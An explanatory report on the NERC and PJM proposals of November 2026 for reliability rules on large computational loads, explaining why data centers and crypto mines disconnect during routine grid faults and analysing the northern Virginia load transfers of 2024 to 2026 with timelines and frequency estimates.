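# The NERC and PJM Proposals of November 2026 on Reliability Rules for Large Computational Loads

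## The two proposals and the grid basics behind them

In November 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and PJM Interconnection separately asked the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve reliability rules for computational loads. A computational load is the electricity demand of a site whose main business is computing, such as a data center, an AI training facility or a cryptocurrency mine. NERC writes the reliability standards for North America's high-voltage grid. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. PJM filed its proposal on November 16, and NERC's reached FERC the same month, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements as Large-Load Transfers Raise Stability*.

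Both proposals stem from a concern about load transfers, in which a facility suddenly moves from grid power to its own batteries or generators. The largest in PJM's history occurred on July 22, 2026, when data centers in northern Virginia drawing about 3,800 MW left the grid after a routine fault on a power line. A NERC working group uses a broader term for such events, "customer-initiated load reduction". The term appears in *Large Load Risk* from Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas.

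NERC's proposal covers the whole country and deals mostly with information. NERC would register the owners and operators of qualifying sites, who would then have to supply data, support engineering studies, maintain communications with grid operators and monitor disturbances. PJM's proposal deals with performance in its own region, setting numerical limits on how far voltage and frequency may stray from normal, and for how long, before a facility may disconnect from the grid. Engineers call staying connected through such a disturbance "ride-through". NERC's first set of standards has no ride-through limits, but PJM reported after the July event that it expected NERC to add them in 2027. If FERC approved both proposals, a large data center in PJM's part of Ohio would be subject to both sets of rules, while one in Georgia, outside PJM, would be subject only to NERC's.

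### FERC, NERC, PJM and the transmission owners

FERC is an independent federal agency that regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act gives it authority over the reliability of the high-voltage grid but assigns the drafting of rules to a separate Electric Reliability Organization, which FERC certifies. FERC chose NERC for that role in 2006. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order of July 16, explains how the two divide the work. NERC develops a Reliability Standard and FERC reviews it. Once FERC approves the standard, it becomes mandatory in the United States, and either body can enforce it. FERC can also order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject by a particular date. The July order, issued six days before the Virginia load transfer, required NERC to submit one for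 computational loads by December 31, 2026.

NERC is a nonprofit corporation, and the industry votes on its standards before they go to FERC. NERC began work on the computational load standards before FERC required it. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider reforms to how large loads connect to the transmission system, and NERC filed comments in favor of prompt action. On March 18, 2026, NERC's Standards Committee authorized a project on computational loads. Two days later NERC's president, James Robb, wrote to FERC that NERC intended to file a first set of standards by the end of the year and anticipated more in 2027. FERC's order made the first filing mandatory because the commissioners wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". NERC took public comments on its drafts until September 18. By October 15 the standards had passed their final industry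 ballot (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*) and were due to go to NERC's board next (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). The November filing reached FERC at least a month before the deadline.

A Reliability Standard binds only organizations that NERC has registered for a function the standard covers, such as owning transmission lines or operating power plants. In the summer of 2026 NERC had no registered function for computational loads, and PJM noted that its Reliability Standards did not apply to them. NERC therefore needed to change its registry and its standards together. For the registry, NERC (2026) proposed two new functions, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator, through revisions to its Rules of Procedure. For the standards, NERC (2026) put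 out three new drafts in August:

- CLO-001-1, on interconnection, studies and modeling data
- CLO-002-1, on operational data and communications
- CLO-003-1, on protection coordination and disturbance monitoring

The same package revised two existing standards, FAC-001 and FAC-002, which deal with the requirements and studies for connecting facilities to the grid.

PJM is a regional transmission organization, which means it operates a grid whose lines belong to other companies. Staff in its control center direct power plants to raise or lower their output so that supply follows demand. PJM also runs a wholesale power market and plans additions to the transmission system. Its tariff sets the terms of its transmission service. FERC must approve the tariff, and PJM cannot change it without going back to FERC. PJM began work on the new rules soon after the July event, and the American Public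 Power Association reported a first proposal in September. That version, PJM's *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026), was an attachment to PJM's planning criteria, whereas the November filing would amend the tariff.

The lines belong to transmission owners, most of them utilities. In northern Virginia, the owner is Dominion Energy. A large data center there connects to Dominion's equipment, and Dominion's protective devices isolate a damaged line. In response to the July event, Dominion therefore investigated the failed line, while PJM cut generation to match the lower demand and called on equipment that could lower the voltage.

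### Frequency, voltage and faults

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so generators must constantly produce what customers are using plus what the lines lose as heat. Frequency shows whether supply matches demand. North American grids carry alternating current that completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), and the large rotating generators turn in step with it. When a block of demand disappears, the turbines briefly keep driving the generators as hard as before. The surplus energy speeds up the machines, and frequency rises above 60 Hz. When demand exceeds supply, the machines lose some of their energy of motion and slow down, and frequency falls.

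Automatic controls on the turbines begin to correct an imbalance within seconds, and operators such as PJM adjust the output of power plants over the following minutes. A sudden loss of demand is harder to manage than a gradual one of the same size because the controls must respond to a change that has already happened. The same loss moves frequency less on a large network than on a small one because more rotating machines absorb the surplus.

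Frequency is the same throughout a synchronized network, apart from brief swings. PJM belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, which covers much of the United States and Canada east of the Rocky Mountains. A load transfer in Virginia therefore slightly changes the frequency in Florida and Ontario too.

Voltage varies from place to place, depending on how much power nearby lines are carrying and on the local supply of reactive power. Reactive power is the part of the flow that moves back and forth between the source and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. It does no net work, but operators need it to hold voltage steady. It travels poorly over long distances, so they must correct voltage problems with equipment close by. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, which lowers the voltage at the far end. If the demand at that end disappears, the line absorbs less and the voltage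 rises.

A large load transfer raises frequency across the network and voltage nearby. A large enough rise in either can damage equipment or cause further disturbances. The voltage rise is especially dangerous where data centers are close together, because it can cause more of them to disconnect. According to PJM, a second group of data centers disconnected on July 22 in response to the high voltage that followed the first group's disconnection.

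Engineers often state a voltage as a fraction of its normal value, called "per unit". On a line that normally runs at 230 kilovolts, 0.7 per unit is 161 kilovolts. Using per unit lets one rule apply to facilities that connect at different voltages.

Most of the disturbances at issue begin with a fault, which is a short circuit on the grid. A tree may touch a line, or a broken part may let a conductor swing against a steel tower. (NERC's formal definition of a fault also includes a broken wire or an intermittent connection.) A very large current flows into the short circuit and lowers the voltage around it. This brief drop is called a voltage sag. The sag gets shallower with electrical distance from the fault, but it can reach many customers at once, including those not directly connected to the damaged line.

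Devices called relays detect the abnormal current and signal circuit breakers to disconnect the line from the grid. On high-voltage lines, this usually takes about a tenth of a second or less. Voltage in the surrounding area then returns to near normal, although the line itself may stay out of service for hours. A fault is "normally cleared" when the protective equipment isolates it as designed. Such faults are routine, and planners build the system to withstand them.

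Grid operators object when a data center disconnects during a normally cleared fault because relays and breakers have typically removed the fault by the time the facility has switched to its own power supply. The grid then has to absorb the loss of the data center's demand, which can be a far larger disturbance than the loss of one line. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, told PJM's members in August that data centers should not disconnect for this kind of fault and that they were doing so too early.

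### How much load is at stake

PJM's rules would apply to Large Computational Loads (LCLs), a new category for computational loads of 50 MW or more. Fifty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. PJM (2026) put the existing LCL in its region at around 10 gigawatts (GW), or 10,000 MW, and forecast that up to 30 GW more would be added by 2030.

Just before the July event, on a summer weekday morning, total demand on PJM's system was 99,984 MW, about ten times the 10 GW of existing LCL. The July transfer equaled more than a third of that 10 GW, though the comparison is loose because some of the sites that left may have been smaller than 50 MW. All of them were in Dominion's part of the system. A single fault can therefore cause a region to lose a large share of its computational load if enough of that load is exposed to the same voltage sag.

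The 2030 figure is an upper limit, since developers may not build everything in the forecast. If they did, PJM would have about 40 GW of LCL, three-quarters of which does not yet exist. This favors early rules, because a developer can choose power equipment and settings to meet a known requirement, while the owner of a running data center has to alter what is already installed. David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, made a similar point in August when he argued that PJM needed its requirements in place before the load arrived.

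NERC sees the same pressure nationally. In comments that FERC cited in its July order, NERC wrote that demand was growing faster than at any time in the previous two decades, and that new large loads were much bigger and quicker to build than earlier ones. That speed is difficult for NERC because it drafts standards through comment periods and ballots, which helps explain why it split the work into phases and began with registration and data.

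### Where the proposals stand

In early December 2026 both proposals were pending at FERC, and neither was in force.

PJM asked for its rules to take effect on January 16, 2027, 61 days after the filing. The Federal Power Act normally requires 60 days' notice for a tariff change. From the effective date, a new LCL would have to demonstrate compliance as a condition of connecting and operating. Existing facilities would have a year from the effective date or from the start of their commercial operation, whichever came later. Even if FERC accepts the proposal on PJM's schedule, facilities already running would not have to comply until January 2028, so PJM would still depend on voluntary changes at its existing 10 GW of sites through the summer of 2027.

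PJM filed a separate proposal about large loads on the same day. It would study connection requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That proposal covers how projects get permission to connect, while the ride-through proposal covers what a facility must do during a disturbance once it has connected.

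NERC's standards will not be binding until FERC approves them, and separate implementation plans set when each requirement would take effect. The next fixed date is March 1, 2027, when NERC's workplan for its second phase is due to FERC. FERC does not expect the plan to be complete, since the problem and NERC's understanding of it are still changing. PJM intends to keep revising its ride-through rules as NERC and FERC issue guidance or standards, and to develop limits on how quickly a large facility may raise or lower its demand.

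## Why data centers leave the grid during a routine fault

When a data center leaves the grid during a routine fault, its own equipment disconnects it. In July 2024, roughly 1,500 MW of load left the grid in Virginia. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* of January 2025, the customers' protection and controls moved all of it to backup power, and utility equipment disconnected none of it. The customers' devices sit at several points between the high-voltage line and the servers, and they react differently to a voltage sag.

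### The path of a voltage sag through a site

Suppose a nearby fault lowers the voltage at a site's grid connection to 0.5 per unit for 60 milliseconds (ms), a little under four cycles of alternating current. The sag reaches the transformers first. *Grid Impacts and Opportunities from Large Digital Dynamic Loads* (Ross, 2025) shows a typical layout in which one transformer lowers the voltage from 230 kilovolts to 13.8 kilovolts and others lower it to 480 volts for the equipment.

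The grid delivers power on three conductors, called phases, and many faults involve only one or two of them. A transformer passes the resulting voltage sag through, but the connections between its windings affect how deep the sag is on each phase on its lower-voltage side. The site's cables reduce the voltage further. The sag at the equipment can therefore be deeper than the one recorded at the grid connection, according to EPRI Journal's *Large Load Ride-Through for Data Centers* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute.

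The next component is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the batteries and electronics that power the computing equipment when grid power is poor or absent. *Large Loads*, a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) (Meier, Wright et al., 2026), describes the most common design, the double-conversion UPS. A rectifier turns the grid's alternating current into direct current, and an inverter turns it back into clean alternating current for the servers. The battery connects to the direct-current link between them and can supply power at any moment.

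Servers draw nearly constant power, and power is voltage multiplied by current. When voltage falls to half its normal level (0.5 per unit), the rectifier has to draw twice its normal current to deliver the same power. Every rectifier has a current limit. One that can carry 125% of its normal current, for example, can maintain full power only down to 0.8 per unit. When the rectifier reaches its limit, it starts to shut down and the battery takes over. The servers keep running, but they stop drawing power from the grid.

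A sag this deep does not always cause a transfer. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents, describes a site of about 200 MW in the western United States that stayed connected through a 0.4-second fault, although the voltage at its main switchboard fell to 0.5 per unit. The current doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes, and the site's equipment evidently had enough spare capacity to carry it.

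Many UPS units also have an "eco" mode, which saves energy by bypassing the two conversions and sending grid power directly to the servers. In this mode, the UPS has to detect a sag and take over within a few milliseconds, long before it is clear whether the voltage will recover. A site can switch between modes, so it may respond differently to identical sags on different days.

Next, the server power supplies convert alternating current to direct current at about 54 volts. Their capacitors can bridge only a very short gap. In measurements Cheerla collected, computing equipment typically dropped out when the voltage fell to 0.5 to 0.7 per unit, depending on how long the sag lasted. Some newer designs replace the central UPS with batteries in the server racks that can support the equipment for tens of seconds.

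Some computational loads lack this protection. AI training centers often have no UPS for their servers, because the software regularly saves its progress and loses only the work done since the last save. Most cryptocurrency mines have neither a UPS nor backup generators, which would add to their costs. In tests that Meier and colleagues cite, one model of mining computer ran continuously at 66% to 130% of its rated voltage but could withstand a complete loss of voltage for only 9.5 ms. A mine full of these machines would switch off during a severe sag. The grid would lose the demand as it does in a load transfer, but the computing would also stop.

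Cooling equipment can take a site off the grid even when the servers are safe. Most fans and pumps run on variable-frequency drives, electronic motor controls with their own low-voltage settings. At one cryptocurrency mine, a drive shut down when the voltage on one phase dropped by 60%, and the whole facility tripped three times before its operator changed the drive's settings. Data centers often put fans and pumps on a UPS but leave out the chillers, the large machines that cool the water or air. If the chillers stop and no reserve is working, the servers have to shut down before they overheat.

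Backup generators are the slowest part of the chain and cover outages that outlast the batteries. Meier and colleagues give typical battery runtimes of one to two minutes at hyperscale sites (very large facilities that usually serve one company), five minutes at cloud and shared facilities, and 10 to 15 minutes at sites serving financial customers. A 60 ms sag ends long before a diesel engine can start. The grid can then supply the site again, so a site that still switches to its generators does so because of its control settings.

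### The ITIC curve

Manufacturers design most of the computing and power equipment in a data center to the ITIC curve, named after the Information Technology Industry Council. The curve shows how long equipment should tolerate a given voltage without being damaged or shutting down. At zero voltage, the limit is 20 ms, or just over one cycle.

Protective equipment on the grid takes longer than that to clear a fault. The six faults in the July 2024 event lasted between 42 and 66 ms, and all of them cleared as designed. Equipment that only just meets the curve can therefore drop out during a severe fault nearby, even if the utility's relays and breakers work correctly. Planners allow for this in their computer models. According to Cheerla, the guidance for sites with unknown settings is to assume that a sag below 0.7 per unit lasting 20 ms or more will cause a transfer, and that the site will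 stay off for the rest of the simulation.

The curve describes what equipment should survive, but data center designers have also used it to decide when to leave the grid. When the voltage falls outside the curve, the site switches to backup power. This makes sense for the servers, but the curve doesn't account for how long grid faults last, how many other sites are experiencing the same voltage sag, or how soon a site should return. According to NLR, a US national laboratory, facilities in northern Virginia effectively kept within the curve's bounds, and the grid still lost several hundred megawatts of demand almost instantly.

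Data center operators also do not pay for the disturbance they cause on the grid when they switch to batteries. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains the incentive in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026): "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything." An operator who sets the threshold too cautiously uses the batteries a little more often, while one who sets it too loosely may lose customers' work. ESIG compares the problem to the 2003 North American blackout, in which power plants' individually reasonable protection settings together took a large amount of generation offline.

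### Event counters

Some data centers also have an event counter, a control that moves the site to backup power after a set number of sags in a short time. The typical setting NERC found was three sags in one minute. A NERC (2025) presentation called this approach "3 strikes you're out". Even if the UPS carries the servers through each sag and returns them to the grid, the third sag triggers the counter, and the site stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

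Counters can work badly with automatic reclosing, a common utility practice. Many faults, such as lightning flashovers, are temporary, so after the breakers disconnect a line, automatic controls wait briefly and reconnect it. If the fault is still there, current rushes into it again, the voltage sags again and the breakers reopen. The two ends of a line may also reclose at different times, so a single round of attempts can cause two sags.

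In July 2024, a device that protects a line from lightning failed and left a lasting fault. The controls tried to reclose each end of the line three times. Both ends made their first attempt together, and the later attempts came separately. The times in NERC's review show how a counter set to three sags in one minute would have responded:

| Sag | Cause | Time since first sag | Duration | Counter |
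|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original fault | 0 s | 42 ms | 1 |
| 2 | Both ends reclose | 0.5 s | 66 ms | 2 |
| 3 | First end recloses | 15.9 s | 58 ms | 3, site moves to backup |
| 4 | Second end recloses | 21.3 s | 50 ms | Site already off the grid |
| 5 | First end recloses | 76.2 s | 66 ms | Site already off the grid |
| 6 | Second end recloses | 81.7 s | 59 ms | Site already off the grid |

The counter reaches its limit less than 16 seconds after the original fault, when the voltage has been low for a total of 166 ms. Most of the load that stayed off the grid that evening disconnected at the third sag.

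Different settings would have changed the outcome. With a 10-second window, the counter would never have gone above two. Cheerla reports that some facilities have since changed their counters, for example to count only sags that last longer than six cycles and fall below 0.85 per unit. Six cycles take 100 ms, so that counter would have ignored all six sags. At a site in Ohio, four sags below 0.9 per unit caused no transfer because the logic counted them differently.

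One argument for counters is that repeated sags drain the batteries. With typical settings in a standard planning model, a site waits 4 to 10 seconds before it begins to return to the grid, then takes another 10 to 15 seconds to restore its full demand. If every sag restarted that process, the six sags in the table would use roughly 40 to 60 seconds of full battery output, though the voltage was low for only a third of a second in total. That is a large part of the capacity of a battery built to last one or two minutes, and the operator cannot know how many more sags will follow.

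If data centers returned to the grid faster, their batteries would supply less energy after each sag, which would weaken this argument. *Integrating Large Loads* (Rashwan, 2026), a presentation of ESIG's recommendations, advises designers to leave counters out and operators to disable existing ones. Counters can disconnect a site after failed reclosing attempts or during a storm, when separate faults may occur close together. PJM's proposed rules would limit their use.

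### Why many sites leave together

Data centers affected by the same voltage sag can disconnect from the grid together without communicating with one another. *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (2026) explains that this happened in 2024, when a sag triggered each facility's independent protection at the same time. Data centers in northern Virginia are close together, so one sag can reach more of them.

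Data centers are more likely to respond to a fault together when their designs are similar. Companies often reuse a working design, including its equipment and settings, from one campus to the next. Savalia points out that utilities normally coordinate their protective devices so that the one nearest a fault acts first and the others wait. Data centers have thousands of similar devices that are not coordinated this way. If they all have a voltage threshold of 0.7 per unit, a sag to 0.65 can trigger them all.

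When the first data centers disconnect, the local voltage can rise and cause others to disconnect, as happened in July 2026. AI training could also spread the drop in demand over a greater distance, because companies sometimes run one training job across several data centers. If one site trips, the others receive a signal to pause, and Meier and colleagues warn that demand could then fall at sites the original voltage sag never reached.

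Grid operators cannot predict the total loss of load by counting the sites below a certain voltage. Cheerla describes a site in Dominion's area that dropped about 20% of its load in May 2025, when the lowest phase voltage fell to 0.72 per unit for 67 ms. In June, the site dropped all of its load during a slightly shallower but longer sag, to 0.75 per unit for 75 ms. The longer duration may explain the difference, or the owner may have changed the settings in between. Data center owners and their suppliers often keep such details confidential, so grid operators have to estimate when a site will disconnect.

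### How sites return to the grid

How long a site takes to return to the grid depends on the equipment that took over its load. A battery UPS can usually return the load to the grid within seconds of the voltage recovering. This still takes longer than the sag itself, because the rectifier has to reset and then increase its current gradually (known as "walk-in"). *Can STATCOM and UPS-Based Voltage Support Mitigate Fault-Induced Reductions* (2026) identifies both steps as reasons demand stays low after the fault has cleared.

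Once a site has moved to backup generators, it typically has to wait 20 to 30 minutes before returning to the grid, because the engines have a minimum run time. A diesel rotary UPS, which uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, moves to its own supply at the first disturbance, and a person usually has to switch it back. A person usually also has to reconnect a site that an event counter has disconnected. In published records, sites took from less than a minute to several hours to return.

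The effect on the grid depends on how soon demand returns. If it comes back within a second or two, power plants have had little time to adjust, and the original balance is largely restored. After several minutes, operators have already turned generation down to match the lower demand, so thousands of megawatts returning at once would leave the grid short of power. Texas RE therefore treats the return as something grid operators must manage, so that consumption does not rise too fast.

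### How load transfers differ from other losses of demand

During a load transfer, the servers keep running on another source even though the grid can still supply the site, apart from the brief sag. The customer may notice nothing, whereas in a blackout customers lose power because the grid stops supplying them.

In load shedding, the utility or grid operator deliberately cuts power to some customers, usually to protect the rest of the system when there is too little power or equipment has failed. In August 2025, load shedding in Baltimore took 20 MW offline for about half an hour after equipment failed at a substation, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025). In a load transfer, the operator doesn't decide to cut the load and learns of the loss only when it appears on the control room's instruments.

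Grid operators can also ask for a move to backup power. On July 2, 2026, during a heat wave, PJM warned large customers that it might require them to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes. PJM did not use the measure, according to ReliabilityFirst, which enforces NERC's standards in much of PJM's territory. The switch would have used the same on-site equipment as a load transfer, but PJM would have chosen the time and prepared for the change.

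In demand response, a customer agrees to reduce consumption in return for money. Most cryptocurrency mines on the main Texas grid take part in such a program and earn a high price for cutting back when power is scarce, which helps balance supply and demand. A load transfer can remove the same number of megawatts when the grid already has enough power, which creates an imbalance.

### The operators' case for their settings

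Data center operators have commercial reasons to leave the grid early. Companies that rent space to other firms often guarantee a minimum uptime in their contracts, and even a short outage can be expensive. These operators do not control their tenants' computing, so they cannot pause it when the voltage drops. They also have to protect expensive equipment, which is exposed to more of the disturbance if the site stays connected.

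Until recently, few grid rules required data centers to stay connected during a fault. Engineers developed ride-through requirements for power plants, and data centers of 100 MW or less had little noticeable effect on frequency, so their designers had good reason to concentrate on the servers. That reason is weaker for newer sites where the utility has set requirements. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) reports that Dominion requires facilities to tolerate several reclosing attempts of about 50 to 70 ms each, which closely matches the voltage sags of July 2024.

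Savalia, who writes in a personal capacity, accepts much of the operators' case and argues that no individual setting was wrong, but wants the industry to abandon counters that keep a site off the grid for hours. Savalia also asks utilities to publish the reclosing sequences on the lines that serve data centers. Operators need to know those sequences to account for them when choosing counter settings.

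Buying different equipment is not yet a simple solution either. Some power supplies and UPS units have software that owners cannot easily adjust, and some existing sites cannot ride through a fault at all. There is also no widely accepted test or certificate to show that a UPS or chiller will meet a grid operator's limits. The EPRI Journal article contrasts this with small generators such as rooftop solar systems, which manufacturers can already certify through established programs.

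## The load transfers of 2024 to 2026 and their effect on the grid

A load transfer raises frequency and local voltage and sends surplus power toward neighboring regions. If the disturbance is large enough, power plants may also disconnect.

### How the grid responds to lost demand

Governors, the turbine controls that act first, respond throughout the Eastern Interconnection, so most of the initial correction to a loss of load in Virginia comes from plants outside PJM. PJM exports the surplus until it lowers its own generation. Governors can help only at plants with room to reduce output. Savalia writes in Power Magazine that machines already at minimum load "have nowhere left to go".

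Operators track the surplus with a figure called area control error (ACE), the difference between a region's actual and scheduled exports, adjusted for frequency. A large positive ACE means the region is producing too much. NERC limits ACE, and an operator that exceeds the limit has 30 minutes to get back within it.

Utilities switch on capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, to hold up the voltage on heavily loaded lines. When the load disappears, the banks keep supplying reactive power that the area no longer needs, which raises the voltage. To lower it, operators can switch the banks off or switch on reactors, which absorb reactive power. Voltage regulators at power plants and devices called static VAR compensators respond automatically.

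The most serious danger is that power plants will trip. Their protective relays disconnect them when frequency or voltage goes too high. A few trips reduce the surplus of power, but many at once can turn it into a shortage and force utilities to cut off other customers. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, has warned that the rise in frequency "could lead to cascading outages of generation and load" (ERCOT, 2026).

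*ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) describes a mild case of load loss in West Texas on December 7, 2022. Several faults hit one substation, and a failed breaker let one of them last 19 cycles, about a third of a second. Demand fell by about 1,560 MW and frequency reached 60.235 Hz. Power plants producing 112 MW tripped, and frequency took more than 12 minutes to recover. Ten large electronic loads, apparently all cryptocurrency mines, accounted for about 162 MW of the loss, while 24 oil and gas sites accounted for about 420 MW. The event is therefore better evidence of how a grid reacts to lost demand than of how computational loads behave.

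### Northern Virginia in July 2024 and February 2025

During the six faults of July 10, 2024, voltage in the area fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. Roughly 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid. About 1,260 MW of it dropped off at the third voltage sag and did not return for hours.

Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled back to 60 Hz in about four minutes. The highest voltage was 1.07 per unit. Katelynn Vance, a transmission planning manager at Dominion, described the response at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). Operators saw voltage rise by 10 kV and took nine capacitor banks out of service within seven minutes. Nearby static VAR compensators each absorbed about 120 megavolt-amperes of reactive power (MVAr).

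NERC concluded that frequency had not risen enough to cause concern and that voltage had not reached a level that threatened reliability, although operators had to lower it. The load also returned without significant trouble. NERC was more worried about future events. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, but not for the loss of this much demand at once.

A second large transfer followed on February 17, 2025, again in Dominion's area and after a transmission fault. Sources disagree about its size. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's annual reliability report, as Utility Dive describes it, gives 1,800 MW. *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025) also gives 1,800 MW. Vance's range for all of Dominion's events up to February 2026 reaches only 1,700 MW. The organizations may have measured the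 drop over different periods or areas, but none of these accounts explains the difference. NERC also recorded a separate loss of 428 MW in February 2025.

The two large events were part of a series. Vance described multiple transfers of 500 to 1,700 MW in northern Virginia since July 2024, each affecting between 18 and 40 substations. In every case a line had a lasting fault, automatic reclosing failed, and Dominion's protective equipment worked as designed. Load took more than three hours to return after the first two events, but most of it returned within about one to 15 minutes after the others.

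Dominion had trouble identifying which sites were responsible because its substation meters could not isolate individual data centers. It relied instead on more detailed meters at the connection points of 51 sites. Some data centers rode through the faults without transferring any load, and their distance from the fault did not explain the difference. Sites owned by the same company sometimes responded differently to similar voltage sags.

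### July 22, 2026

The largest transfer began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a wire on a 230 kV line in Ashburn, Virginia, pulled free from the metal sleeve that held it at a tower. In preliminary findings that accompany Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), Dominion attributes the failure to overheating caused by incorrectly tightened bolts. The failure caused a 28,800-ampere short circuit between two phases just outside Dominion's Roundtable substation.

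The protective equipment cleared the original fault and every reclosing attempt in two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 ms. No relay misoperated and no breaker stuck, so this was a normally cleared fault. One data center fed current back into the fault during three attempts, but Dominion's equipment still isolated the line.

Dominion's log gives the sequence to the second:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
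| 7:56:09 | Line opens, recloses immediately and opens again |
| 7:56:15 | Operators receive abnormal-voltage alarms |
| 7:56:25 | Roundtable end recloses and opens |
| 7:56:30 | Enterprise end recloses and opens |
| 7:56:33 | First load loss: 2,970 MW |
| 7:57:25 | Roundtable end recloses and locks out |
| 7:57:30 | Enterprise end recloses and locks out |
| 7:57:40 | Second load loss: 1,099 MW; a capacitor bank opens at Ashburn |
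| 7:57:54 to 7:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks open |
| 7:59:05 to 7:59:55 | Two reactors switch on |

The first loss came eight seconds after the line carried current into the fault for the third time. Most of the sustained loss in 2024 similarly came at the third sag. PJM attributes the second loss to the high voltage that the first one caused. The log is consistent with that explanation, but two more reclosing attempts failed in the 15 seconds before the second loss, and the resulting sags may also have contributed.

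PJM recorded a 3.8% fall in total demand in 65 seconds, from 99,984 MW at 7:55:40 to 96,205 MW at 7:56:45. ACE went from −246 MW to +3,928 MW in about a minute, and frequency reached 60.092 Hz. In the 30 seconds before 7:56:45, PJM's exports rose by 3,185 MW, from 2,119 MW to 5,304 MW. This increase equaled most of the lost load, so power plants elsewhere in the Eastern Interconnection made most of the first correction.

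The two sets of times do not quite match. PJM recorded nearly the whole fall in demand by 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion logged the second loss. The discrepancy could come from clocks, delays in reporting readings, or how each organization assigned times to the losses. It has little effect on the total, but makes it harder to determine what triggered the second group of sites.

Dominion's area lost a much larger share of its demand than PJM as a whole. Demand there fell 22% between 7:56 and 7:57, from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW. The sites that left the grid were in both of northern Virginia's main data center clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties. Dominion puts the clusters' maximum loads at about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW respectively, so the transfer equaled about 60% of their combined maximum, although the two clusters do not necessarily peak together.

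Some capacitor banks switched off automatically when voltage rose too high, and operators switched off the rest. The last action in Dominion's log came less than four minutes after the fault. Power plants also helped lower the voltage. One near the data centers absorbed 266 MVAr of reactive power, and one farther away absorbed 150 MVAr.

Neither company gives a peak voltage in its presentation. The scale on PJM's chart of six 230 kV substations stops at 244 kV, or 1.06 per unit, which suggests that voltage there stayed below that level. The chart does not cover the substations closest to the fault, where voltage could have gone higher.

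PJM ordered power plants to reduce output and brought ACE back within its limit in nine minutes; NERC allows 30. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes, far sooner than most of the load in 2024. Texas RE notes that existing controls restored normal conditions but took longer than usual because the change in power flow was so large.

### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the July 2026 transfer range from about 3,000 MW to more than 4,000 MW. They come from different measurements:

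| Figure | What it represents |
|---|---|
| More than 3 GW | Early PJM figure, reported by Reuters |
| 3,779 MW | Fall in PJM's total demand over 65 seconds |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in demand in Dominion's area over about a minute |
| 4,069 MW | Sum of the two losses in Dominion's log |

Power Magazine took the early figure from Reuters. That figure and Texas RE's "roughly 3,000 MW" are both close to the first loss of 2,970 MW, though neither source says it left out the second loss. PJM's August figure of about 3,800 MW matches the fall in PJM's total demand. In November, PJM (2026) gave a figure of "nearly 3.9 GW", which matches the fall in Dominion's area.

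The figure for Dominion's area is probably the better measure, because PJM's total also includes changes in demand elsewhere. On a summer weekday morning, rising demand in other states could easily have hidden 90 MW of the loss. The two losses add up to about 200 MW more than the fall in demand in Dominion's area, perhaps because some sites in the first group returned to the grid before the second group left. A battery UPS can bring a site back within seconds.

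These figures all measure a drop in demand on the grid, not the number of data centers that transferred load or how much each one transferred.

### A rough check of the frequency rise

The frequency that PJM recorded can be compared with a simple estimate. Engineers describe a network's resistance to frequency changes by its frequency response, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. NERC's *M-4 Interconnection Frequency Response* defines it as the combined change in demand and generation for a given change in frequency. The expected rise after a loss of demand is therefore:

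Frequency rise = 0.1 Hz × load lost ÷ frequency response

NERC's *OY 2025 Frequency Bias Annual Calculations* (2025) gives two figures relating power to frequency in the Eastern Interconnection. The bias settings that regional operators use to adjust area control error (ACE) for frequency add up to 4,714 MW per 0.1 Hz. The minimum response that NERC requires of the whole network is 923 MW per 0.1 Hz.

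For a loss of 3,779 MW, the predicted rise is 0.080 Hz, to 60.080 Hz, using the sum of the bias settings, and 0.41 Hz, to 60.41 Hz, using the minimum requirement. The recorded peak was 60.092 Hz, so the first estimate was close and the second was much too high.

The close match is partly luck. Neither value measures how the network actually responds, and frequency may not have been exactly 60 Hz before the event. Demand also fell in stages, which gave the governors time to act. For July 2024, the same method predicts a peak of 60.032 Hz, but the actual peak was 60.047 Hz, so the method misses about a third of the rise.

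Working backward from the recorded peaks gives a rough response for each event, assuming that frequency started at 60 Hz:

| Event | Load lost | Peak frequency | Implied response per 0.1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Texas, December 2022 | 1,560 MW | 60.235 Hz | About 660 MW |
| Virginia, July 2024 | 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | About 3,200 MW |
| Virginia, July 2026 | 3,779 MW | 60.092 Hz | About 4,100 MW |

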